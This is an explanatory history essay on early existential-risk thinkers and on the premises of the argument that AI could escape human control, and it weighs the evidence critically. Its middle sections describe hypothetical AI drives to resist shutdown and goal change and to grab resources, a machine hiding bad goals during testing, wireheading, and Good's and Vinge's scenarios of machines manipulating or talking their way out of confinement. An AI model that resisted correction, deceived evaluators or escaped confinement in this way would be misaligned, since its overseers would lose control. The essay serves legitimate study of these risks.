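# Early Existential-Risk Thinkers, Their Unfashionable Conclusions, and How Far Such Reasoning Can Be Trusted

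## The early thinkers and the three technologies they worried about

Between the 1960s and the 2000s, a small number of writers and researchers argued that three technologies, none of which existed, would decide the future of the human species: machines more intelligent than people, factories that build things molecule by molecule, and computers that run copies of human minds. Many of them worked outside the sciences on which these claims rested, and most scientists who noticed the claims rejected or ignored them. The idea of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, came from this group, as did much of today's research on the dangers of AI. Their history also bears on how far anyone should trust an argument that looks careful but whose conclusion most experts find absurd.

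Fear of human extinction predates the thinkers described here. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, traces it from Lord Byron and Mary Shelley to the scientists who raised alarms after 1945. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed a manifesto on the hydrogen bomb in 1955. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model in *Science* of nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling that soot from a nuclear war might cause. These people had two advantages that most of the thinkers in this section lacked: they were eminent, and the weapons they feared were already in arsenals.

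### The three technologies

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of products by placing molecules exactly, under computer control. Its central device would be the assembler, a molecular machine that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules. The American engineer Eric Drexler gave the idea its first book-length treatment in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Coal and diamond are both carbon, but their atoms are arranged differently. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) lists what control over such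 arrangements might bring: diamonds from coal, the removal of tumours, an end to most disease and ageing, and the rapid manufacture of weapons on a vast scale. People feared the idea mainly because of replicators, which would be assemblers that could also copy themselves.

Whole-brain emulation, which the early writers usually called "uploading", means scanning a brain and running a model that reproduces its inner workings as well as its behaviour. In Bostrom's account, the procedure starts with a very detailed scan. Tiny robots might make it by taking the brain apart, or microscopes might image the brain in thin slices. A computer would use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful machine would then run the combined model. If this worked, memory and personality would carry over into software, and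 the emulation could live in a virtual world or control a robot body. Even enthusiasts disagreed about whether the emulation would be the same person as the original.

### The Foresight Institute and the Extropians

The earliest of the organisations was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards introducing it safely. It still gives out grants, prizes and fellowships. Its gatherings in California became a place where people tried out unusual views about the future on one another.

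The Extropians were a looser group of transhumanists, people who think that humanity should use technology to go beyond the limits of its biology. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, says the magazine had several thousand subscribers and counts Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, among its well-known supporters. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from a think tank sympathetic to the movement, the computer scientist Hans Moravec gave the main address at the first Extropian conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, and Drexler also spoke.

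The mailing list was more important than the conferences. Its members in the 1990s included Bostrom, who was then a student; Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden; the economist Robin Hanson; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school as a teenager to teach himself. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom and Yudkowsky often corresponded. Bostrom called the quality of the postings "varied (putting it mildly)", but he also thought the best were well ahead of anything in print on the same subjects. He was a participant, which is a reason to trust his praise somewhat less.

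Outsiders were less impressed. In 1995 *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan's cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members hoped to live forever and to privatise the oceans and the air. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more academically respectable and free of the "cultishness" that critics had found in the earlier kind.

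### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, citing the institute's tax filings, gives its original purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The organisation that later became best known for warning against superintelligence began by trying to build one. It started developing its own programming language in 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. The timeline dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. By 2010 the institute's official purpose included safe AI and raising the odds that humanity survives its future technologies.

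The institute had no university backing and relied on donations, which it began to accept in April 2001. Its first large backer was the technology investor Peter Thiel, who matched gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important funder until 2015. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2013.

### Bostrom's paper on existential risks

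Bostrom, then teaching at Yale, wrote the paper that gave the group's worries a common name. He presented it at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. The following month Bostrom (2001), in a message headed *Existential Risks*, told the Extropians' list that a presentable version was ready and that he would give it again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. It was published in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the new name of the transhumanists' own online journal. Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to this paper, but at every stage its audience was largely people who already took the subject seriously.

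Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) starts by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. For example, a stolen car is a personal and endurable risk, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Even a world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule over the whole planet might not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover.

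He divided existential disasters into four classes:

- *Bangs* are sudden extinctions, through accident or deliberate destruction.
- *Crunches* leave humans alive but permanently unable to develop into something more advanced, for example because civilisation collapses and the easily mined coal and oil have already gone.
- *Shrieks* are futures in which a more advanced "posthuman" civilisation does arise, but realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. One case is a single uploaded mind that improves itself, takes over and remakes the world to its own taste.
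- *Whimpers* are slow. A posthuman civilisation evolves, over a long time and beyond recall, into one that contains almost nothing of value.

Only the bangs are uncontroversially disasters. Whether the other classes count as disasters depends on a view of what humanity is for, and Bostrom's view was transhumanist. Under his scheme, it would be a disaster if humanity never got past its present technology, even if everyone were content. Beard and Torres accordingly describe the field's first wave as resting on a "techno-utopian" outlook. (Torres once supported the movement that grew out of this work and is now one of its sharpest critics.) A reader who rejects that outlook can still accept the paper's claims about extinction.

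Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly from most to least probable:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
7. Something unforeseen
8. Disasters from physics experiments
9. Natural disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
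11. Runaway global warming

He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion. He put nanotechnology first because, in its mature form, it would allow someone to build bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter, and these could consume or poison the biosphere. Designing such robots seems considerably easier than designing a worldwide defence against them, so there would probably be a period when attack was possible and defence was not. A ban would be hard to police because the work would need no rare isotopes or large industrial plants. Even if defences came in time, rival states might race to arm themselves and have strong reasons to strike first. He ranked accidents lower because careful engineers could avoid self-replication or make the robots depend on a chemical not found in nature. He relied on earlier writing on nanotechnology for the assumption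 that such machines are possible, and did not try to establish it himself.

The third entry, and the one most likely to surprise a newcomer, is that we might be living in a simulation that someone could switch off. Future computers might run so many detailed simulations of past civilisations that most minds like ours would be simulated. Bostrom granted that some would find it frivolous to list this beside nuclear war, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless somebody refuted the argument. The fourth entry, superintelligence, gets a short paragraph. Its designers might give it the wrong goal by mistake. If it were told to solve a mathematical problem, for example, it might turn the whole solar system into a calculating device and kill the person who asked.

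Late in the paper, Bostrom gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He attached no date to the figure, which covers existential disasters in general, not only extinction. He based it on the balance of direct and indirect evidence, which he said he lacked the room to detail. He gave no probabilities for the individual items on his lists, so the figure is not a sum of them. He also thought the exact number mattered little, because with so much at stake even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention.

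### Why the three technologies came as a package

People who believed in one of the three technologies tended to believe in all of them. This was partly because the same few hundred people read the same magazine and went to the same meetings, but there was also an argument that whichever technology arrived first would help bring about the others. Bostrom expected superintelligence to speed up the development of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology, in turn, would make uploading much easier. An uploaded mind might then become superintelligent. Its owners could run it faster or give it more computing power, and it might eventually work out how to improve itself, with each version better at designing the next.

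The order in which the technologies arrived therefore mattered a good deal. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could advise on policy and would speed up nanotechnology, shortening the time between dangerous replicators and a working defence. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless reaching superintelligence through uploading turned out to be important.

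If the links hold, anyone who thinks one of the technologies is likely should also think the others are more likely. But each link concerns what would follow if one of the three existed, and none is evidence that any of them can exist. That evidence has to come from computer science, chemistry or neuroscience, where the specialists had their own opinions.

### The Future of Humanity Institute, and what "unfashionable" meant

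In 2005 the study of existential risk gained a base at Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, had given the university more than £70 million, which Ough says was then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of the money paid for the institute. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, puts the initial funding and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The Oxford Martin School, in *The Future of Humanity Institute*, says its direct funding ended in 2012, though Sandberg counts another £1.2 million through a programme on future technology. He attributes 60% of the institute's income up to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% to private donors.

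For its first few years the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg, one of the three, recalls strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, and says they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". An EU project on the ethics of human enhancement was an early mainstay, and work on risk models for Amlin came later. Outside members of the appointment panels limited whom the institute could hire. Sandberg writes that many of its topics once met with "sneers of derision".

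These thinkers could publish in journals. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, a remarkable number for so small a group, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the work may have served the grants more than the mission. It was harder to get posts and money for the questions its members cared about most. Nanotechnology funding followed a similar pattern. By 2005 the field was attracting billions of dollars a year in research funding worldwide, but very little went to anything like Drexler's assemblers, and mainstream researchers were trying to distance themselves from his claims.

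In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. This may well have been fair about existential risks as a general category, but it was less fair to the specialists on nuclear war or asteroid impacts, who had written a good deal about those subjects. He blamed the neglect on the novelty of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, and a reluctance to think about depressing things. He did not consider that scientists might have looked at some of the claims and found them wrong.

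After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, the institute grew to about 40 staff. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. It announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

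Accounts of the reasons differ. Sandberg says that faculty bureaucracy suffocated the institute. Ough also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, who thought that the institute had suffered badly for being uncooperative, and a don from another department who had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". There was also a scandal in January 2023, when Bostrom published and repudiated a 1996 message to the Extropians' list in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, but by then the hiring freeze was more than two years old. In its statement, the university spoke only of considering the best structures for research, and acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field".

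## The argument that intelligent machines could escape human control

The early thinkers built their case about AI from pieces that had been accumulating for decades. Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines in 1863, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas up to 1993, finds that they changed gradually as they passed from one person to another. Put together, six premises make up the strongest early version:

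1. Thought is a physical process, and a machine can in principle carry it out. Alan Turing argued this from the theory of computation, and by 1951 he expected machines eventually to take control.
2. Computers will become powerful enough to do it. Hans Moravec argued this in 1988 from the trend in the price of computing.
3. A machine that is good at designing machines will design better ones, which will design better ones still. I. J. Good proposed this in 1959 and again in 1965. That it could happen at all is close to a deduction, but claims about its speed rested mostly on analogies with evolution.
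4. High ability does not bring good goals with it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued this on theoretical grounds.
5. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist interference and to gather resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, derived this from the economic theory of rational choice.
6. Switching the machine off, or locking it up, may fail. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, supported this mainly with analogies to politicians and prisoners.

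Anyone who accepts all six premises should expect people to eventually build a machine that has reasons to resist them and some chance of succeeding. But some of these premises had much better support than others.

### Thought, machines and computing power

In the 1930s Turing had shown that one general-purpose machine can carry out any calculation that any other computing machine can, given enough time and memory. So if the workings of a brain can be calculated, a digital computer can reproduce them. Turing avoided arguments about what thinking is by defining it as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought this definition removed many philosophical objections. In 1951 Turing said that once machines had begun to think, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

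Vinge acknowledged two well-known critics, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and allowed that if either was right, superhuman machines might never exist. This probably concedes too much to Searle, whose best-known argument is that a machine could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing. Such a machine could outwit people anyway. Penrose holds that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, which would block the argument if it also kept computers from performing as well as people.

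Moravec began thinking about computing power in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe was too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) explains how he estimated the human brain's computing power. He compared the retina, whose function was well understood, with computer-vision programs that did roughly the same job. Detecting edges and motion as the retina does took about a billion operations per second, and scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10 trillion for the whole brain. An earlier, rougher method had given one trillion, and a later one, which scaled by volume instead of neuron count, gave 100 trillion.

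On a chart Moravec compiled in 1974, the cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the hundredfold spread in these estimates shifts the date by only ten years. A larger error would be more serious. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted Moravec's view of the hardware, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than was generally believed. If they were right, the machines of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude too weak. Closing that gap would take fifty years at the same rate, and Vinge thought the trend would end before then.

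Fast hardware also needs the right program. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues at the Singularity Institute departed from Moravec, suspecting that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight. If the software arrives late, they argued, cheap hardware may by then be plentiful enough to run many copies of it at high speed. If McCarthy was right, intelligent machines might therefore arrive later but more suddenly.

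### Machines that design machines

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The argument relies heavily on the definition, which strictly implies only that the machine could take one step beyond human designs. An intelligence explosion requires many steps, and the process would stall if they became too small or too slow.

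In 1962 Good had given a reason to think the steps would be easy. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. He inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a better design.

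Good listed several ways this could go wrong. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, though he thought its owners could avoid this by letting it improve itself, for instance by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, because very large brains might run into organisational problems that can't be solved, as large companies and countries do. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, because human brain size has more mundane explanations, such as the risk of people becoming top-heavy.

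### A simple model of self-improvement

A short equation shows what is at issue. Let I be a machine's ability at AI research, and suppose that the machine works on improving itself:

dI/dt = c·I^k

The left side is the rate at which ability grows. The constant c sets the initial speed, and the exponent k measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress: doubling I multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^k. When k is 1, the solution is exponential growth, I(t) = I₀·e^(ct), where I₀ is the starting ability. For any other k it is

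I(t) = [I₀^(1−k) + (1−k)·c·t]^(1/(1−k))

When k is below 1, the quantity in brackets grows over time, and ability grows more slowly than exponentially. With k = 0.5, for example, ability grows roughly as the square of time. When k is above 1, the quantity in brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero at t* = I₀^(1−k) / ((k−1)·c). At that moment the formula gives infinite ability, which mathematicians call a singularity.

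The difference is easiest to see in doubling times. Suppose that I starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

| k | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 23.4 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 0.6 years |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen, since some physical limit would presumably intervene first. The claim is only that the curve might fit well over a large range of ability before then.

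An intelligence explosion in the strict sense therefore requires k to be above 1. The argument about losing control requires only that machines far surpass human ability before people can respond. Steady exponential growth would be enough if the doubling time were a month, and growth with k below 1 could also suffice if c were large enough. Even a high k would not be enough if a ceiling lay just above the human level.

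It is also hard to say what k is without a unit of intelligence. *The Curve of Capability*, an essay sceptical of intelligence explosions, points out that each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points to a chess program, and treats this as a general rule. If so, exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in chess ratings, and the same history gives k = 1 when measured in computing power and k = 0 when measured in ratings. The relevant scale for self-improvement is how fast the machine can do AI research, which nobody had measured in the 2000s.

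Yudkowsky's main evidence for strong feedback came from evolution, as Good's had. Natural selection turned something like a chimpanzee's brain into a human one without any sign that each improvement was harder to get than the last. He thought the returns had, if anything, risen. This is a fairly loose analogy with a single case. It assumes that selection for intelligence did not itself become stronger over the period, and it compares natural selection with writing software, which is a different process.

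More recent work replaces the analogy with quantities that someone could in principle estimate. Ord describes a model from the economics of innovation in which two effects slow research down. Extra researchers duplicate one another's work, so progress grows only as the number of researchers raised to some power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, at a rate β. If AI systems do the research, every gain in their efficiency also adds to the number of researchers, and the exponent k is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the number of researchers of the same quality and leaves out any gain in their intelligence.

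His own results make a literal singularity less likely. Each improvement requires a person or machine to build and train the next system. If that always takes at least three months, say, the growth curve cannot have a vertical asymptote, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so this gives Good's critics only limited support.

### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

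In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had both been on the Extropians' list, debated the speed of an AI takeover at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014. They used "foom" to mean that one machine or project goes quickly from unremarkable to dominant.

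Hanson expected the arrival of AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view with the example of gears, which led to steam engines, which led to railways, each invented and improved by different people. An AI project would likewise buy its chips, electricity and most of its software from others. It would sell what it made, and competitors would copy its best ideas. Improvements would feed back through the whole economy, and no single project could easily outgrow the suppliers and customers it depended on.

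Hanson was disputing what I stands for in the equation more than the size of k. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. That corresponds to k = 2 and is some of the best evidence anyone has offered for explosive growth. But this was growth of humanity as a whole, and it did not require one village to take over the others.

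Yudkowsky replied that economic history was a poor guide because it was all produced by human brains, whose design had hardly changed. People had improved their tools, institutions and knowledge, but an AI that could rewrite itself would also change the mind making the improvements. He also pointed out that humans had overtaken the other apes through a fairly modest change in brain design, not by trading with them. In a post of December 2008, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that if you turn a process capable of significant progress on itself, "you should either see it flatline, or FOOM", and that progress at a familiar human pace was extremely unlikely.

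One exchange tested this against the chip industry. Engineers use computer chips to design better chips, and the result had been decades of steady exponential improvement, which looks like neither a flatline nor a foom. Yudkowsky doubted that this feedback loop was strong. He guessed that Intel's engineers would hardly slow down if they had to use computers from ten years earlier, and invited correction. A former Intel engineer replied that chip design time depended closely on computing power, because so much of the work was simulation. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips. The correction did not settle the debate, since making chips also takes factories, money and physical experiments, but it does suggest that such a loop can run for a long time at a moderate speed.

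Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's model was very stark and left out items found in even the simplest standard models of growth. He titled one of his last posts in their collected exchange "What Core Argument?". Yudkowsky conceded that most AIs would not take off, and that a self-improving system could stay stuck for a very long time if its returns were flat.

Much depended on how many of its discoveries a project could use without sharing them. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a later mathematical model of the dispute, lets a project divide its effort between improving itself and trading with others. If most of the useful improvements are private, the outcome resembles the one Yudkowsky predicted. Given what was known in 2008, Hanson had the better evidence, because he could point to a long record of growth, while Yudkowsky argued that the record would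 stop applying. This is a reason to doubt that one machine would suddenly take over, but a weaker reason to think that people would stay in control, since an economy of many fast-improving machines might also leave them behind.

### Ability without good goals

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) had already described the problem of specifying a machine's goals in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. He compared machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. In one story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better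 be sure that its purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener worried about mistakes in a machine's instructions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom went further and argued that a machine clever enough to see the mistake would have no reason to correct it. More intelligence would help the machine work out what its designers meant, but it would care about that only if someone had succeeded in building that concern into its goals. In Bostrom's example, a machine turns the solar system into a calculating device because its designers mistakenly made a subgoal its overriding goal. In 2012 he gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

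Yudkowsky and colleagues feared that a machine indifferent to people might put the energy and materials that people need to other uses. They dismissed the robot rebellion, in which machines resent their low status as a primate might, as science fiction. They also thought human values were too complicated to write down as a short list of rules.

The main objection to this premise is that morality may be something a mind can discover. If so, a superintelligence might discover what is right, as it would discover mathematical truths, and act on it. Yudkowsky once believed this, as he recounted in a series of posts in September 2008. As a teenager he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He reasoned that if anything was truly worth doing, a superintelligence would work out what it was and do it, and if nothing was, there was nothing to lose.

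By his account, he began to think about giving an AI a morality around 2000, initially as a precaution in case this reasoning was wrong. Trying to work out what that would involve undermined his original view. He came to think of an AI as a process that pushes the world towards whatever its goal specifies, with nobody inside to notice that the goal is bad. By then he had founded an institute to build such a machine, and he concluded that success might have killed everyone.

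Yudkowsky changed his mind about one premise, that intelligence brings goodness, without any new experiment or fact to prompt it. He still expected superintelligence to arrive and to be enormously powerful, but those beliefs now supported nearly the opposite policy. It counts in his favour that he gave up a view he had argued for in public and built an organisation around. It would count for more if he had also given up the belief that superintelligence was the most important subject in the world, but he kept that belief, and the institute's work remained just as urgent as before.

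Good changed his mind in a similar way, but more slowly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1998 autobiographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

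A philosopher can still believe that intelligence leads to goodness if they think that moral truths exist and that understanding them is enough to motivate anyone. But a designer who relies on this view is betting on two disputed claims in moral philosophy, and the second has to be true of machines as well as people.

### Resisting interference

Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while switched off, you should try to avoid being switched off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that at some of his lectures audience members had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

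The longer version starts from a theorem in economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk at the University of Memphis, illustrates the theorem with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will drive round in circles, spending time and fuel without getting anywhere better. Under certain assumptions, an agent can rule out all such losses only by behaving as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical scale of how desirable each outcome is. A system that can modify itself therefore has a reason to remove its inconsistencies and move towards behaving this way.

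Several tendencies follow for nearly any utility function:

- The system will protect the function from change, because a future version with other goals would not serve the present ones.
- It will protect itself from destruction.
- It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, since these help with almost anything.
- It will improve its own hardware and software, and treat barriers to doing so as problems to solve.

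Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He allowed some exceptions to the first drive, since a system might change its utility function to make a credible threat of retaliation or to save storage space. He also discussed how a machine might cheat. A chess robot told to make its internal count of victories as large as possible could simply increase the count, much like the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what happens in the world.

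Omohundro's logic is sound for the systems he defined, which choose whichever actions are most likely to achieve a goal in the world. It is less clear that any given AI will be such a system. An ordinary chess program does not resist being switched off, because it searches only for chess moves and has no representation of its power supply. The theorem does not help much here, since it requires preferences to be consistent but does not restrict what they are about. A machine could consistently prefer to obey its operators, or to stop work at five o'clock. Omohundro allows for this by acknowledging that the drives can be "counteracted". His claim that they will appear by default therefore depends partly on a prediction that engineers will build systems that plan over long periods and understand their own place in the world. The prediction is reasonable because such systems would be useful,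 but it does not follow from the theorem.

The same reasoning applies to good goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. A machine that shared human values would protect them just as firmly. But a machine with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, because its makers would destroy it if they knew its goals. If so, good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of good goals than it appears.

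### The off switch and the locked room

Wiener thought people might fail to stop a machine even if it did nothing to prevent them, because if it worked much faster than they did, they might not learn that anything was wrong until it was too late. Good (1970) added the example of a machine that plays politics. It recommends older men as its operators, because they will not worry about losing their jobs, and sees that they are well paid. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. People give the machine influence in return for good advice, so it never has to break out of anything. Good concluded that we should watch the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

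Vinge was arguing against Eric Drexler, who expected superhuman machines but thought people could use them safely by confining them or building rules into them, and then examining their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner. Given enough time, he thought, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

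This is an analogy, though persuasive as a story, and it gives the prisoner an advantage that may not exist. A prisoner does not learn facts about the guards by thinking for longer, and a guard can refuse to act on advice he does not understand. Vinge himself doubted that speed was the most important thing about superintelligence, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. A machine with a better kind of mind might need much less time, but nobody could check what such a machine could do.

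Vinge was more convincing about the people confining the machine. They build it to use its answers, and each precaution makes those answers slower to arrive or less useful. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. He also expected a legal ban to fail, because the economic and military advantages were so large that a country that held back would only ensure that someone else built the machine first.

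## Why AI researchers doubted the danger, and how opinion changed

Most leading AI researchers in the 2000s did not think that machines might escape human control. Their doubts came mostly from long experience of trying to get computers to do anything intelligent, and they rarely answered the argument for this danger premise by premise.

### The sceptics' reasons

After more than fifty years of research, robots still could not see or hear in any useful sense. Researchers had written programs that could search, plan and reason, but many of these relied on something else to describe their surroundings. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from around 2014, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gives the example of Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005 that drove around "blind". People who had spent their careers on such machines had good reason to think talk of superintelligence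 was premature.

AI researchers also saw no mechanism for an intelligence explosion. Good had argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, but no existing program could do this, and nobody could explain in detail how one would. Some doubted that people could build even the first such machine. In a discussion on a computer science blog in 2009, Jan Van den Bussche granted that humans are machines but questioned whether we would ever understand ourselves well enough to program a computer to think as we do. Lance Fortnow, whose post *The Singularity* (2009) had started the discussion, went further and said that human self-awareness and reasoning were beyond any computer. Several readers raised the difficulty with this view by asking him what exactly the brain does that a computer cannot.

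Another objection was that an intelligent system need not have a will of its own. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, complaining that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". This is probably the sceptics' best argument, because Omohundro's drives apply only to systems that pursue goals in the world. But companies had obvious commercial reasons to build such systems.

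Finally, the warnings came from futurists and novelists, and they sounded like religious prophecy. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, said that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). This resemblance doesn't show that the ideas are false. But scientists can't examine every alarming claim about their field, so it was reasonable to start with harms that were closer and easier to study.

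### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, came close to making these doubts official. In 2008 its president, Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, none of them from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The members included Etzioni, Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Stanley.

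The panel's members worked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The panel chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report, limits the comparison. The biologists had faced an urgent problem in the middle of a research moratorium, while AI researchers called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

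One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with popular fears about the long term and reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. The co-chairs reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup advised scientists to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. Panelists still agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could establish how likely the different versions were.

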